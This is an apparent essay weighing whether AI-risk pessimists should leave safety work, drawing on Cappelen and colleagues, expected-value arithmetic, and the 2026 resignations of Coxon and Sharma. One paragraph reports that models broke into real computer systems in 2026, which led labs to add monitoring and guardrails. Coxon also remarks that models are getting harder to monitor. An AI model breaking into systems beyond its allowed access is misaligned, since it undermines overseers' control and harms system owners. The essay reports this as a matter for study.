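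Cappelen and colleagues treat holism, the view that more than the first failure matters, as a challenge to the third premise. In one version, a terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and you can save only the village. If you save it, his first successful attack will be on the town, which is larger, but you should still save the village. Similarly, even if a final AI catastrophe is coming, safety measures can prevent smaller disasters before it. Cappelen and colleagues reply that nobody can be sure of a final catastrophe, since a superintelligent system might ignore people. They also suggest that AI which seems safe would attract more money, and so make the catastrophe come sooner.

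If failure is less than certain, the first premise is false and the argument as stated fails. But that alone doesn't justify giving the climber chalk. If the chalk gave her a 10% chance of reaching the top and a 90% chance of dying, she would still be better off with a broken leg. A defender of safety work has to show that it makes success likely enough, or that an early failure would not be so much better than a later one.

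The second is easier to show for AI than for the climber, because a climber with a broken leg stops climbing, while AI companies may fix the fault and carry on. Suppose an early disaster would kill 100,000 people and leave humanity with a 15% chance of avoiding extinction, while safety work would prevent the disaster and leave humanity with a 20% chance. The safety work is then clearly better. If the percentages were reversed, safety work would save those 100,000 people but lower humanity's chance of avoiding extinction by five percentage points, which amounts to 400 million lives lost on average. The argument therefore depends on whether an early disaster would protect people better than safety work would.

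Nobody knows how much people will learn from AI failures that kill no one, but the failures of 2026 give a little evidence that they can learn something. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails, after their models broke into real computer systems that summer. Those failures happened without anyone withholding safety measures to cause them. A plan to let 100,000 people die so that others learn from it would need far better evidence than this.

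The argument is also weak for the most extreme pessimists. Cappelen and colleagues admit in a footnote that if damage has a maximum, the argument applies only until a failure would be fatal. Someone who expects the first serious failure to kill everyone has no reason to want it sooner, since delay gives everyone more years of life. She might still worry that a more powerful system would do something worse than kill people, which is why Cappelen and colleagues doubt that damage has a maximum.

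For someone choosing a project, the third premise is the most useful one to check. It is most plausible for work that makes models reliable enough to sell, and Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that much alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. It is least plausible for work that would stop AI from becoming more capable. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences of their argument. A pessimist who accepts their argument may therefore have more reason to campaign for a halt than to leave AI risk.

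### The chance that one person averts doom

Some critics call AI safety work a Pascal's mugging. In that thought experiment, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises an enormous benefit in return. You don't believe him, but if the benefit is large enough, even a tiny chance that he is honest seems to make paying worthwhile. People who work on AI risk sometimes reply that they aren't relying on a tiny chance, because p(doom) is high.

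That reply confuses the chance of a disaster with the chance of preventing it. Suppose a town has a 50% chance of flooding tonight, and a stranger offers to prevent the flood by singing to the river if you give him your wallet. The chance that paying him will prevent the flood is practically zero. Similarly, a career choice should depend on the chance that doom would happen without a particular person's work but not with it. That chance can be zero even if p(doom) is 90%, and it may be larger for someone whose p(doom) is 50%, because the logistic curve is steepest there.

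Suppose a field of 5,000 people will together lower the risk of extinction by five percentage points. Each person lowers it by one in 100,000 on average, but returns diminish, so the next person to join might lower it by only one in a million. That would still save 8,000 of the people now alive, on average. If she could instead save 200 lives over her career by working on malaria, she would save at least as many by working on AI safety if she lowered the risk by at least one in 40 million.

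A chance of one in 40 million isn't absurdly small. One vote may be about as unlikely to decide a large national election, and few people think voters are falling for a Pascal's mugging. The weakness of the calculation is that the five percentage points are a guess. She is in the same position as the person in the street if her only argument is that nobody can prove her chance is below one in 40 million, but not if she can explain how her project would reduce the risk and has some evidence that projects like it work.

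She may also cause a catastrophe, for example by helping a company build a dangerous system sooner. Suppose she has a three in a million chance of averting a catastrophe that would otherwise happen and a two in a million chance of causing one that wouldn't. The difference is one in a million, so her career again saves 8,000 lives on average. But if her chance of causing a catastrophe is four in a million, her career causes 8,000 more deaths than it prevents, on average. Nobody can measure chances this small, so she has to rely on broader judgements about whether her kind of work does more good than harm.

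Ngo had a similar doubt about safety tests and almost any governance work. A project that is as likely to harm as to help adds nothing on average. Malaria work can go wrong too, but it is very unlikely to kill everyone. So a person who can't tell whether her AI work helps or hurts has a good reason to do something else, even if she is right that the stakes are enormous.

### What else she could do

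Pessimism can also lower the value of work outside AI. Suppose a mosquito net saves a child who would then live another 65 years. If there is an 80% chance that everyone dies in ten years, the child's expected remaining life falls to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 65 = 21 years, so the net loses about two-thirds of its value. A medical discovery that will take 20 years to reach patients loses four-fifths of its value, because there is only a 20% chance that anyone will be alive to benefit.

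Someone who leaves AI work because she expects doom soon should prefer projects that help people or animals quickly. Relieving pain this month is worth almost as much even if she is right, and so is improving conditions for farmed chickens, since those raised for meat usually live for only weeks. If she leaves because she thinks her own work is useless, but expects humanity to survive, she has no reason to hurry and can compare the alternatives as anyone else would.

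She could also try to make failure less bad, and her knowledge of AI might still be useful there. Stockpiled protective equipment would help if someone used an AI system to start an epidemic, and manual controls could keep water flowing if an AI system disabled the usual ones. Neither would do much against a superintelligent system trying to kill everyone. If she mainly fears that people will slowly lose power, she could work on laws that protect their income and political rights. These might make the loss more bearable, though a system powerful enough to ignore people could ignore the laws too.

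Some measures both help prevent a disaster and limit the damage if one happens. Cappelen and colleagues imagine fixing handles to the rock face, which would make the climb easier and give the climber something to grab if she fell. They accept that this could be a good idea even if it leads her to climb higher. A reliable way to shut down AI systems might similarly encourage companies to take more risks but also limit the harm when something goes wrong.

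Or she could give more of her time to private life, like Thorstad's person who will probably not survive the year. This is reasonable if she has almost no chance of affecting the outcome. It may be reasonable even if she has some chance, because few people think that morality requires anyone to give up everything else for a one in a million contribution. But she should be careful with choices she can't undo. If she is 80% sure that the world will end within ten years and spends her pension, she has a one in five chance of living on without it. Working fewer hours and taking a long trip now would give her much of the benefit with less risk.

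### Two people who left

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months there. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, though he still had equity in OpenAI, his previous employer. He feared that the race with competitors would force Anthropic to cut corners, though he hadn't seen it compromise safety to stay ahead. He also said models were becoming harder to monitor.

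At both companies, Coxon had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. His job was to make models more capable, so he was not giving up on alignment research when he quit. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he at first meant only to leave, then decided the resignation itself could be useful. He also suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. He stopped doing work he thought added to the danger and started trying to persuade others to slow down, which is still work on AI risk.

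Mrinank Sharma is a closer example of someone who turned to a different kind of life. He led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team and had worked on reducing the risk of AI-assisted bioterrorism. *Anthropic AI engineer quits to pursue career in poetry* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that he resigned in February 2026 to pursue poetry. He warned that "the world is in peril" but gave no specific reason for leaving. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes him on how hard it is "to truly let our values govern our actions". That could describe a disagreement with the company as easily as despair about alignment, so his choice is poor evidence of what pessimism leads people to do.

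Coxon told an interviewer that many of his colleagues agreed that the industry's course was very risky. By his account, published in The Bhutanese, they stayed because they thought the race would happen anyway and the best they could do was make their own work as safe as possible. This reasoning is sound for someone whose replacement would be less careful, but weaker for someone whose work mainly speeds up the race. She would still need to consider whether objecting publicly would do more good than staying. The effect of a public objection is hard to predict. Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views within about a day, but Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, notes that more senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023.
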